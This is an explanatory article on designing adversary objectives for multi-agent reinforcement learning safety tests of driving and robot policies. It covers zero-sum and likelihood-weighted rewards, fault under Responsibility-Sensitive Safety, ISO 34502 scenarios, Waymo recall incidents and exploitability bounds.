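# Adversary design in multi-agent reinforcement learning safety testing: how the opponents' objective decides which failures a test finds

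## What an opponent's objective does in a safety test

Testers use adversarial testing with multi-agent reinforcement learning to look for failures in a learned agent, such as the program that drives an autonomous car, before anyone relies on it. They put the agent into a simulator and train other agents to interact with it. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used this approach on simulated cars and on humanoid robots in penalty shootouts, and a closely related method on software that keeps aircraft apart.

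The *ego agent* is the agent under test. Any other learned agent in the simulation is an *opponent*, even if it behaves harmlessly. An *adversary* is an opponent whose reward rises when the ego agent does badly or fails. Each agent follows a *policy*, a rule (usually a neural network) that turns what the agent observes into an action. An *episode* is one run of the simulation, and an agent's *return* is the sum of its rewards over the episode.

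The *failure rate*, the share of episodes in which the ego agent fails, depends heavily on what the tester rewards the opponents for. In *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi (2019) tested a rule-based car on a simulated road with one trained car. The failure rate was 3.4% when the trained car earned reward only for its own driving, and 98.0% when it earned reward only for the tested car's failure. The tested car and the road were the same both times, so each failure rate applies only to the opponent objective used to measure it.

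### The test as a Markov game

The usual model of such a test is a Markov game, which extends single-agent reinforcement learning to several agents. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) has a compact definition. A game with $N$ agents consists of:

- a set of states $S$; in driving, a state holds the position and speed of every car, the layout of the road and the colour of the lights
- a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$, such as steering angles and accelerations
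- a transition function $P$, which takes the current state and one action from each agent and returns a probability distribution over the next state
- a reward function $r_i$ for each agent
- a distribution $\rho$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less

At every step all the agents act at once, the simulator draws the next state from $P$, and each agent receives its own reward. Agent $i$'s return is $G_i = \sum_t \gamma^t r_i^t$, and training adjusts its policy to raise the average return. Real drivers do not see the whole state, so driving versions of the game usually add a set of observations for each agent. For example, in the simulator that Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used for *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a car observes itself, its neighbours within 50 metres and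 up to 128 nearby pieces of road.

The game has a separate reward function for each agent. Chess is *zero-sum* because one player's win is the other's loss, so the opponent's reward is exactly the negative of the ego agent's. Driving is *general-sum*. Two drivers compete for a gap in the traffic, but both lose if they collide, and most of the time each can reach its destination without hindering the other. Unlike the rules of chess, the rules of the road don't determine the opponent's reward, so the tester has to write it.

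This difference also affects how strong a failure is as evidence. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against simulated robots. They kept to zero-sum games because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative game like driving. A perfect driver relies on other people staying roughly in their lanes, and somebody who is willing to crash can always exploit that. Losing a zero-sum game to an opponent that never stands up is fairly clear evidence of a weakness in the loser, much clearer than a crash on the road would be.

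### Freezing the ego agent

Training several agents at once is difficult because each agent's environment changes as the others learn. A tester can avoid much of this difficulty by freezing the ego agent's policy while the opponents train.

Suppose there is one opponent. From its position, a step of the game now runs as follows. The opponent picks an action $a$ in state $s$. The ego agent's action $b$ comes from its fixed policy $\pi_{ego}(b \mid s)$. The simulator then draws the next state $s'$ from $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$. Averaging over what the ego agent might do gives a new transition function in which the ego agent no longer appears as a player:

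$$P_{opp}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_{ego}(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

The same substitution works for the reward. The result is a Markov decision process, the ordinary single-agent problem for which standard reinforcement learning algorithms exist. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the fixed ego vehicle as "absorbed into the environment dynamics". The formula does this literally, making the tested car part of the opponent's environment, just as friction is.

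The opponent needs no access to the ego agent's internals for this. It only has to play many episodes and observe the results. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries for 20 million time steps each, under 3% of what the tested policies had used for their own training, and the adversaries still beat most of them reliably. The ego agent need not be a neural network either. Wachi's was a set of hand-written rules with no reward function at all, and the opponents learned only whether it had failed. (One objective is then unavailable: a tester cannot minimise a reward that does not exist without first inventing it.)

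Gleave and colleagues argue that a frozen ego agent is realistic for safety-critical systems, because standard practice is to validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining does not introduce new problems. A test result therefore applies only to the version of the policy that was tested. Updating the policy changes the opponent's environment, so the strategies the opponent learned earlier may or may not still work.

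With several opponents, the reduction to a single-agent problem is incomplete. The ego agent becomes part of the environment, but each opponent still learns while the others' policies are changing. Wachi accepted this and used a multi-agent training algorithm. Ruan and colleagues used one policy to control all the surrounding vehicles together, which makes the problem single-agent again.

The algorithm searches for whatever opponent behaviour scores highest under its reward. If that behaviour is useless to the tester, better training will only find it faster.

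### Why testers train opponents at all

A simpler test would put the ego agent into normal simulated traffic and wait for it to fail. Popular simulators already include such traffic. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reports that they typically move the other vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. But if an ego agent fails with probability $p$ per episode, the tester needs $1/p$ episodes on average to see one failure, and many times that to see the different kinds of failure.

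For competent drivers, $p$ is tiny. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States, and as much as one crash per 24,800 km on the more difficult streets of San Francisco. Deaths are even rarer. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) uses a figure of about 100 million miles per fatality for an autonomous car as safe as a human driver.

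Learned policies can now drive very long distances without an incident in simulation too. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) cites a result from Gigaflow, a large driving simulator, of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. Gigaflow's cars learned by *self-play*, in which the other agents are copies of the learning agent, each pursuing its own reward. Someone who watched one of those cars for a million kilometres would probably see no incident.

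Cornelisse and colleagues tested one self-play driving policy in two kinds of traffic, and no other car in either was trying to cause a crash. The policy had a collision rate of 1.0% among copies of itself, which are about the most accommodating traffic it could meet. The rate was 2.7% among cars replaying recorded human trajectories. Replayed cars cannot react, and some of them drive into the tested car from behind, but the collisions that the tested car caused still came to 2.1%.

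Varying the traffic by hand does not necessarily expose failures. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020) tested two car-following policies behind a lead vehicle that performed scripted manoeuvres, including emergency ones, with random speeds, accelerations and road friction. These tests produced no collisions. Under similar driving conditions, an adversary trained to control the lead vehicle found failures in both policies.

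*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) reports that a learned search needed a median of 5 episodes to make a simulated racing car hit a wall, compared with 1,000 for random testing. The median speed-up across the five agents was 198 times. The adversary chose the shape of the track and did not drive a second car, so the result shows how much guided search can speed up testing but is little evidence of how well opponents trained to drive would do the same.

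Rare failures also make the opponent harder to train. If it gets a reward of 1 when the ego agent fails and 0 otherwise, and the ego agent almost never fails, the opponent gets thousands of zeros and learns nothing from them. Testers therefore tend to add a guiding term. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) gives its adversary a small reward at each step for being closer to the ego car than a safe distance, in addition to the reward for a crash. This speeds up learning, but the opponent then maximises a slightly different reward from the one the tester had in mind, so the full reward formula is worth reading.

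### The objectives in one notation

The objectives in use are more similar than they look. Let $G_{ego}$ be the ego agent's return and $G_{own}$ the opponent's return from its own task, such as arriving quickly without a crash. Let $F$ be 1 if the ego agent fails in the episode and 0 otherwise. Let $V$ be 1 if the ego agent could have prevented the failure with some feasible action, and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be the probability that ordinary traffic would produce the opponent's sequence of actions. Each row below gives a quantity that the opponent maximises on average over episodes.

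| Objective | What the opponent maximises |
|---|---|
| Minus the ego agent's reward | $-G_{ego}$ |
| Bonus for a named event | $F$ |
| Own reward only | $G_{own}$ |
| Own reward plus a weighted adversarial reward | $G_{own} + \alpha G_{adv}$ |
| Likelihood-weighted failure | $\log p$, among episodes with $F = 1$ |
| Avoidable failure only | $F \times V$ |

Minus the ego agent's reward is the zero-sum objective. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) is a recent driving example, with a generator of traffic trajectories that minimises the driving policy's expected return. In a game that somebody wins and somebody loses, this comes to the same thing as a bonus for the event "the ego agent loses", and the choice between the two hardly matters. In driving it matters a great deal, because a driving reward usually covers more than crashes. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control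 for Autonomous Vehicles*, reward their ego car for speed and penalise it for collisions, but reward the adversary for collisions alone, so that it has no reason to spend its effort on slowing the car down. (Their adversary tampers with the ego car's observations and does not drive a vehicle. The reasoning about rewards is the same.)

An opponent rewarded only for its own outcomes is not an adversary. Cornelisse and colleagues, for example, give every car +1 for reaching its goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Such opponents can still be dangerous. Sisask and colleagues draw the size of each car's collision penalty at random, and some of the resulting drivers largely ignore collisions, though none is rewarded when the ego agent fails.

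Wachi's formula takes the opponent's own reward and adds an adversarial reward $G_{adv}$, weighted by $\alpha$, which the opponent earns when the ego agent fails. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the own-reward objective, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches a pure bonus for failure. The interesting cases lie between these extremes, but the formula doesn't determine a suitable $\alpha$, so the tester has to find one another way.

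The likelihood-weighted objective comes from adaptive stress testing, a method that Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) set out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*. The aim is to find the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) has a clean version of the reward:

- 0 when a failure occurs
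- $\log p(a)$ for each action $a$ on the way there
- a very large penalty if the episode ends without a failure

The sum of the logarithms equals the logarithm of the probabilities' product, so of two sequences that both end in a crash, the likelier one earns a higher reward. The penalty for ending without a crash is large enough that any crash, however unlikely, earns more than none. Unlike the other objectives, this one requires a model of how likely each action is in ordinary traffic.

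The objectives in the last row of the table exclude crashes that nobody could have prevented. Ruan and colleagues train their traffic policy to maximise the risk to the ego car while keeping a score for physical feasibility above a threshold. Humeniuk and colleagues give the adversary a 30-point bonus for a collision only if it kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. Otherwise, it receives a penalty that depends on how far inside the safe distance it was. Because these criteria differ, a crash could count as avoidable under one but not the other.

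The objectives also suit different testing goals. The Stanford AI Lab distinguishes three goals for a test adversary: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is. A bonus for crashes suits finding any failure, and the likelihood-weighted objective is designed to find the most likely one. The number of crashes that a trained adversary causes is not an estimate of how probable failure is on a real road.

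### An invented example with five manoeuvres

A small example with invented figures shows the differences. A car near the ego car makes a single choice among five manoeuvres, and the episode then plays out. The ego agent is frozen, so each manoeuvre has a fixed average result.

| Manoeuvre | Ego agent's return | Best return any ego agent could get | Collision probability | Opponent's own return | Share of human drivers who do it |
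|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Assertive cut-in | 7 | 9 | 0.02 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Cut in at a legal gap, then brake | 3 | 8.5 | 0.30 | 7 | 0.005 |
| Crawl ahead | −6 | −5 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.0049 |
| Ram | −5 | −5 | 0.98 | −10 | 0.0001 |

The ego agent's return combines progress, comfort and safety, as driving rewards usually do. The next column shows the return of an ideal driver in the same position. An opponent that crawls delays everyone stuck behind it, including an ideal driver, and also delays itself. An opponent that rams the ego car ruins the trip for both cars.

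Choosing once among five options doesn't require reinforcement learning, since the best choice is the largest (or smallest) number in a column. Real opponents choose repeatedly. The adversary of Humeniuk and colleagues also has five actions (change lane left or right, speed up, slow down, carry on), but it picks one at each of up to 40 steps. That allows about $9 \times 10^{27}$ sequences, so the team trains a policy instead of trying them all.

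An opponent that minimises the ego agent's return will crawl, because crawling gives the ego agent a return of −6, the lowest value in the first column of figures. A tester who uses this opponent to look for the worst case will find a traffic jam and hardly ever a collision.

An opponent that maximises the probability of a collision rams the ego agent, which causes a collision with probability 0.98. The test report would show a very high failure rate, but only one human driver in ten thousand performs this manoeuvre, and an ideal driver would do no better against it than the ego agent did.

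An opponent that maximizes only its own reward makes the assertive cut-in, which earns it 9, instead of keeping its lane, which would earn 8. The cut-in is plausible driving, and nearly a tenth of human drivers do it. It leads to a collision 2% of the time, so the tester will find some failures but needs about 50 episodes for each.

None of these three opponents cuts in at a legal gap and then brakes. That manoeuvre ends in a collision 30% of the time, although an ideal driver would avoid the collision and earn a return of 8.5.

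## Deciding which failures the test should find

Preferring the cut-in followed by braking to the other four manoeuvres is a judgement about which failures matter, and the tester has to make it before writing a reward. It helps to ask four questions about a simulated crash separately:

- *Avoidability*: could the ego agent have prevented the crash with some feasible action?
- *Fault*: was the ego agent responsible for it under a stated rule?
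- *Plausibility*: would a real road user behave as the opponent did?
- *Frequency*: how often does the situation arise in real traffic?

The answers often differ. The crashes in this table are imaginary, and the frequencies are only rough guesses.

| Crash | Avoidable? | Ego agent at fault? | Plausible opponent? | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car runs into the back of the ego car, which is boxed in at a red light | No | No | Yes | Common |
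| The car ahead brakes hard for debris, and the ego car, following too closely, hits it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fairly common |
| A car cuts in close ahead and brakes, and the ego car brakes too gently | Yes | Depends on the rule | Yes | Uncommon |
| A car crosses the centre line and steers at the ego car whichever way it turns | No | No | Barely | Almost never |
| A car drives in circles in the ego car's lane, in plain view from 200 metres, and the ego car drives into it | Yes | Yes | No | Almost never |

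A tester who cared only about frequency would start with the crash at the red light, which shows almost nothing about how the ego car drives. But discarding every implausible opponent would exclude the circling car, and the test would miss a serious defect, since a policy that hits a clearly visible car may well hit a broken-down one too.

Plausibility and frequency are easy to confuse, but a manoeuvre can be entirely plausible for a human driver and still happen only once in a million kilometres. Someone who knows traffic can judge plausibility by watching a single episode, while estimating frequency requires data on how often real drivers get into the same situation.

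### Avoidable by whom, and from what moment

Whether a crash was avoidable depends partly on how far back the tester looks. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off hours. Waymo reported minor injuries.

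Once the child was in view, the car may have been unable to stop in time. It could perhaps have slowed down ten seconds earlier because of the other children, the crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution in those surroundings, which largely concerns what it did in those earlier seconds. A simulator that checks only whether braking in the last second would have helped could label the crash unavoidable and discard it.

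Whether a crash counts as avoidable also depends on whose driving ability is the standard. Ruan and colleagues separate crashes that no braking or steering could have prevented from crashes that were beyond the ability of the tested policy. A tester who defines "avoidable" by what the ego agent itself can manage will discard the crashes that reveal its worst weaknesses. For example, if the policy never learned to brake hard, every crash that only hard braking could have prevented would count as unavoidable.

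If a test should find only collisions that are the car's fault, the opponent's objective needs a rule for assigning fault. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, show a simulated pedestrian colliding with the front corner of a car at a crosswalk, even though the car brakes strongly and behaves properly at every time step under a formal rule of responsibility. In another of their test set-ups, the car stops well ahead of the crosswalk and the pedestrian walks up to it anyway. A plain bonus for collisions would reward the opponent in both cases.

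### Fault under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The formal rule that Corso and colleagues used is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at the driving-systems company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They start from the fact that no driver can guarantee never to be in a crash. A car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a busy highway has no action that rules one out, and it could avoid such positions only by staying parked. They therefore aim for a car that never *causes* a crash and can compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes.

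RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't take the right of way if others haven't given it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind takes some time to respond and, in the worst case, is still accelerating during that time. Then it brakes with at least a certain minimum force until it stops. The gap is safe if the cars don't touch:

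$$d_{min} = \left[ v_r \rho + \frac{1}{2} a \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2 b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_{max}} \right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time and $a$ is the highest acceleration during it. The rear car brakes at $b_{min}$ or harder, and the front car at no more than $b_{max}$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

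Take two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², minimum braking of 5 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| $v_r \rho$ | What the rear car covers at its current speed before it responds | 12.5 m |
| $\frac{1}{2} a \rho^2$ | The extra distance from accelerating during that time | 0.25 m |
| $(v_r + \rho a)^2 / 2 b_{min}$ | The rear car's braking distance, now from 26 m/s | 67.6 m |
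| $v_f^2 / 2 b_{max}$ | The front car's braking distance, which is subtracted | 39.1 m |

The safe distance is 41.3 m in total, from the front bumper of the rear car to the back bumper of the front car. About 28 m of it comes from the difference between the two braking distances, because the front car brakes hard and the rear car is only guaranteed to brake moderately. If the rear car were also guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance would fall to 15.9 m.

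When a gap becomes shorter than the safe distance, each car owes a *proper response*, and a car that fails to give it is responsible for any crash that follows. For a driver who is moving sideways into a gap that is already too short, the proper response is to stop moving sideways. A driver who completes the cut-in anyway is at fault. (The fifth rule still applies to the car behind, so an ego agent that could have braked in time and didn't is not entirely in the clear.)

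### The same cut-in under another rule

Humeniuk and colleagues use a simpler safe distance in Dynasto, their system for training adversaries. They assume that both cars brake at 5 m/s², so the braking distances cancel when the cars travel at the same speed. At 25 m/s, the safe distance is then 10 m, made up of the 5 m covered in a reaction time of 0.2 s and a fixed margin of 5 m.

The two figures are further apart than they look. The 41 m in RSS is clear road between bumpers, but Humeniuk and colleagues measure the distance between the vehicles' positions. If those positions are the centres of cars 5 m long, a distance of 10 m leaves only 5 m of clear road.

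RSS and the rule in Dynasto can blame different cars for the same crash. Suppose an opponent cuts in 20 m ahead of the ego car, with both at 25 m/s, and brakes at once, and the ego car hits it. Under RSS with the values above, the gap is less than half the safe distance, so the crash is the opponent's fault. Under the rule in Dynasto, the opponent kept twice the necessary distance, so the crash is a valid failure of the ego agent.

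Neither rule shows whether the ego agent could have avoided the crash. Suppose the opponent brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego car responds after 0.5 s without accelerating. If the ego car can also brake at 8 m/s², as a car with good brakes can on a dry road, it needs a gap of 12.5 m and stops with 7.5 m to spare. If it can manage only 5 m/s², it needs about 36 m, and braking alone can't prevent the crash.

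In *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving*, De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki extend RSS to let a car swerve into the next lane, and they find that this lets it follow more closely and still be safe. Ruan and colleagues point out that RSS distances are deliberately conservative, so filtering by them would exclude many situations that a car could still escape. That caution makes sense for a car on the road, but it can remove some of the best cases from a test.

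"Safe under RSS" means little unless the parameters are given. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero, because their simulated car had no delay, and both braking figures to about 6.9 m/s². With those values, two cars at the same speed would need no gap. They warn that the parameters affect which failures a test finds. At the other extreme, an unlimited $b_{max}$ treats every car in front as stationary, which raises the safe distance in the example to about 80 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because choosing them means deciding what drivers may assume about one another.

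A single set of values may not be enough either. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how vehicle condition, road geometry and the environment affect RSS. Allowing for the worst case can greatly restrict what a car may do, and in some situations it still doesn't guarantee safety. Conditions that change during hard braking are especially difficult. A tester who varies road friction should therefore recalculate the safe distance for each episode.

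### What ISO 34502 contributes

The International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), or ISO 34502, gives guidance on choosing and evaluating test scenarios, starting from road driving instead of a formula. It covers only limited-access highways and excludes misuse and cybersecurity.

Testers who follow the standard first identify reasonably foreseeable *risk factors*, conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, and then organise them into a catalogue of *critical scenarios*. Humeniuk and colleagues count 24 critical scenarios in the standard, 21 of them with two vehicles, and build their test on four in which the other car starts the manoeuvre. The catalogue gives testers a starting point for plausibility, but an opponent can still behave implausibly within a listed scenario, for example by cutting in absurdly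 close.

The standard also defines a *hazardous scenario* as one in which harm occurs unless something other than the automated driving system prevents it. If another driver has to swerve to avoid the ego car, the scenario is hazardous even if nobody crashes. An opponent rewarded only for collisions receives no reward for finding such a scenario.

ISO describes two common kinds of objective for the pass mark. One limits how often something may happen, such as no critical behaviour in a given number of hours of operation. The other requires the system to prevent any accident that a "competent and careful human driver" would prevent. Under this second objective, whether an accident counts as avoidable doesn't depend on the limits of physics or the abilities of the tested policy. It can be lenient because, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note, an automated car usually responds faster than a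 person and can brake more effectively, so it could match the human benchmark and still fail to prevent a crash it could easily have prevented.

Much of the analysis is independent of the car being tested, so a regulator can reuse it for different systems. The exact speeds and distances that make a scenario hardest still depend on the system, and trained opponents are well suited to finding them.

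### What real failures look like

A tester can compare simulated failures with the failures of Waymo's driverless taxis that US authorities have examined since autumn 2025. Most of the failures they examined involved no collision.

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around its front, near students getting off. NHTSA opened the first investigation of this behaviour (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

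NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had a feature to stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. A safeguard against one failure, blocking traffic, had led to a more dangerous one.

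Waymo updated the software on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was complete, according to the agency's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA is investigating whether the fix was adequate and has not yet reached a finding.

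*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one of the later incidents, which had a different cause. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a query to a human remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, and there was no crash. A simulator that contains only the driving policy and other traffic would not reproduce the assistant's mistake, however well the tester trained the opponents.

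Waymo cars have also repeatedly entered closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April 2026 in which the cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It updated the cars in June.

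*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports another eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo filed another recall the same day because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. An earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerned cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

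The record does not describe another road user trying to cause a crash in any of these cases. The buses were picking up or dropping off children, and the cones marked a closed lane. The school bus recall, and probably some of the construction cases, involved a conflict between two reasonable aims that the software resolved badly. To provoke that kind of failure, an opponent has to create the conflict rather than ram the ego car. For example, it could keep a bus stationary with its stop arm out while the ego car appears to be in the bus's way.

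If a tester sets $F$ to 1 only for a collision, the Santa Monica crash counts as a failure, but every school bus and construction incident described here scores 0. To find such failures, the tester has to specify them as events in the simulator, such as passing an extended stop arm, entering a closed lane or blocking a junction for longer than a set time.

### Limits of the public record

Crash reports alone would have missed most of these incidents involving Waymo's cars. NHTSA learned of the Santa Monica collision from a mandatory crash report, but it opened its investigation of the Atlanta incident after a media report and listed no crashes. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

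The number of known failures also depends on who records them. Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations related to the software fault, all from before mid-November 2025. In early December, the Austin school district alone reported 20 illegal passes since the school year began, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. The two counts cover different periods and use different definitions, so they don't contradict each other. The bus in the NTSB's case had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, and a district without such cameras would probably notice fewer incidents.

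We can't calculate a failure rate from these files, because they don't give the number of stopped school buses or closed lanes that the cars handled correctly. The cases also aren't a representative sample of crashes, because regulators open investigations when they suspect a defect, and all of these involve one company. So we can't tell from them who starts most robotaxi crashes or which types of crash are most common. Rivers also cites Waymo's own claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The school bus files don't contradict this claim, because a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count.

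## Opponents that minimise the ego agent's reward

With a zero-sum objective, the tester doesn't need to list failures, because the opponent's reward is the negative of the ego agent's. Any gap in the ego agent's reward therefore carries over to the test. For example, if that reward has no penalty for driving past a stopped school bus, the opponent gains nothing by provoking the ego agent to do so.

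### What an optimal opponent would guarantee

Let $J(\pi, \nu)$ be the ego agent's average return when it follows policy $\pi$ and the opponent follows policy $\nu$. A designer who wants the ego agent to do as well as possible under the worst opposition has to solve a *minimax* problem:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu} J(\pi, \nu)$$

A tester with a frozen ego agent needs only the inner half:

$$W(\pi) = \min_{\nu} J(\pi, \nu)$$

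An opponent that reaches this minimum is a *best response* to $\pi$. No opponent $\nu$ with the same powers can push the average return lower, so $J(\pi, \nu) \geq W(\pi)$ for all of them. This bound makes the zero-sum objective attractive. A tester with one optimal opponent in the simulator would know that no drunk, careless or malicious driver of the same car could bring the average return any lower.

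*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compares a policy's floor, its average reward against the worst possible opponent, with the *value of the game*, the highest average that any policy can guarantee itself. The difference is the policy's *exploitability*. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0, because a player who picks at random averages 0 against any opponent and no policy can guarantee more. A player who always picks rock loses every round to an opponent who always picks paper, so the floor is −1 and the exploitability is 1.

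Even with a perfect opponent, the floor under the ego agent's return holds only for opponents with the same powers, which cover what they can observe, what they can do and where the episode starts. A floor found with one opposing car therefore doesn't hold for two. The floor also doesn't limit how often crashes happen. In the earlier example with five manoeuvres, the crawling car set the floor but hardly ever caused a collision.

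### Why trained opponents miss the bound

A trained opponent is only one of the opponents included in the minimum, so the ego agent's return against it is at or above that minimum by an unknown amount. A terrible result proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but a good result may only mean that the opponent was poor. For example, if the ego agent always picks rock in rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that has learned only to pick rock will draw every game, and the tester will see no weakness.

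Timbers and colleagues measured the gap in games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. In a large two-player poker game, a policy that always calls had an exact exploitability of 2.33 big blinds (a betting unit) per game. Their learned opponent reached 1.61, or 69% of that. Against a policy that acts at random, the same method recovered 99%, so the shortfall depended heavily on the policy under test. Someone testing a driving policy can't measure this shortfall because they have no exact value to compare with.

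Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, show the same problem in simulated robots. They trained each robot alongside a zero-sum adversary that could add a small disturbance to the robot's actions, then swapped adversaries between training runs that differed only in their random seed. The robots earned high rewards against their own adversaries and very low rewards against adversaries from any other run. All the adversaries had the same powers, so the high rewards were far above the lowest that such an adversary could force.

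One example is a robot that walks east while an adversary controls the wind. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and a wind from the south will topple it. Robots that trained against three adversaries coped much better when their adversary was swapped for another. Freezing the ego agent stops it from specialising against one opponent in this way, but the opponent's training can still settle on a mediocre strategy.

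Researchers still estimate the worst case by training an opponent. *NashPG* (2025), which presents a learning method for competitive games, calculates exploitability exactly for two small poker games. For larger games, it trains a new opponent against the frozen policy at each checkpoint. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar test on agents for the fighting game Street Fighter. Agents that had trained against other learning agents were mostly harder to exploit than one that had trained alone, but it was difficult to produce an unexploitable agent with existing methods.

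### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) strongly influenced the modern use of zero-sum adversaries in deep reinforcement learning with *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to train robots that would still work outside the simulator, where friction and mass differ from the simulated values. They treated such differences as extra forces, because an unexpectedly slippery floor affects a walking robot much like a push on its feet. They then trained an adversary to apply these forces.

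The adversary received the negative of the robot's reward at every step. The robot first trained for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trained against a fixed robot, and they kept alternating. The five tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and moving four simple bodies that swam, hopped, walked or ran. Pinto and colleagues chose where the adversary could push, such as the walker's feet, and how hard.

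They trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds. With no disturbance, the best policy on the running task scored 5,444 after adversarial training and 5,093 after ordinary training. On the walking task, the scores were 5,854 and 5,418. The other three tasks showed no gain in the best policy. The benefit was clearer when the team changed the robots' mass or the friction of the floor. In something close to a safety test, they also froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. The adversarially trained policies held up better.

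The adversary's behaviour was easy to understand in the pole-balancing task. When the cart was moving fast, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up further to keep the pole upright, and could run out of track.

Pinto and colleagues warned that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task. The limit on the adversary's force is therefore a large part of the test's design, and the minimax formula doesn't specify it.

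Later results were less encouraging for training with a single adversary. When Vinitsky and colleagues varied the hopping robot's mass and friction, the average reward was 1,182 after training with no adversary, 1,094 with one and 2,039 with three. On a separate set of harder variations, the reward rose from 472 with no adversary to 913 with one and 1,598 with three. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that Pinto and colleagues had more success with a single adversary because they chose its points of attack carefully.

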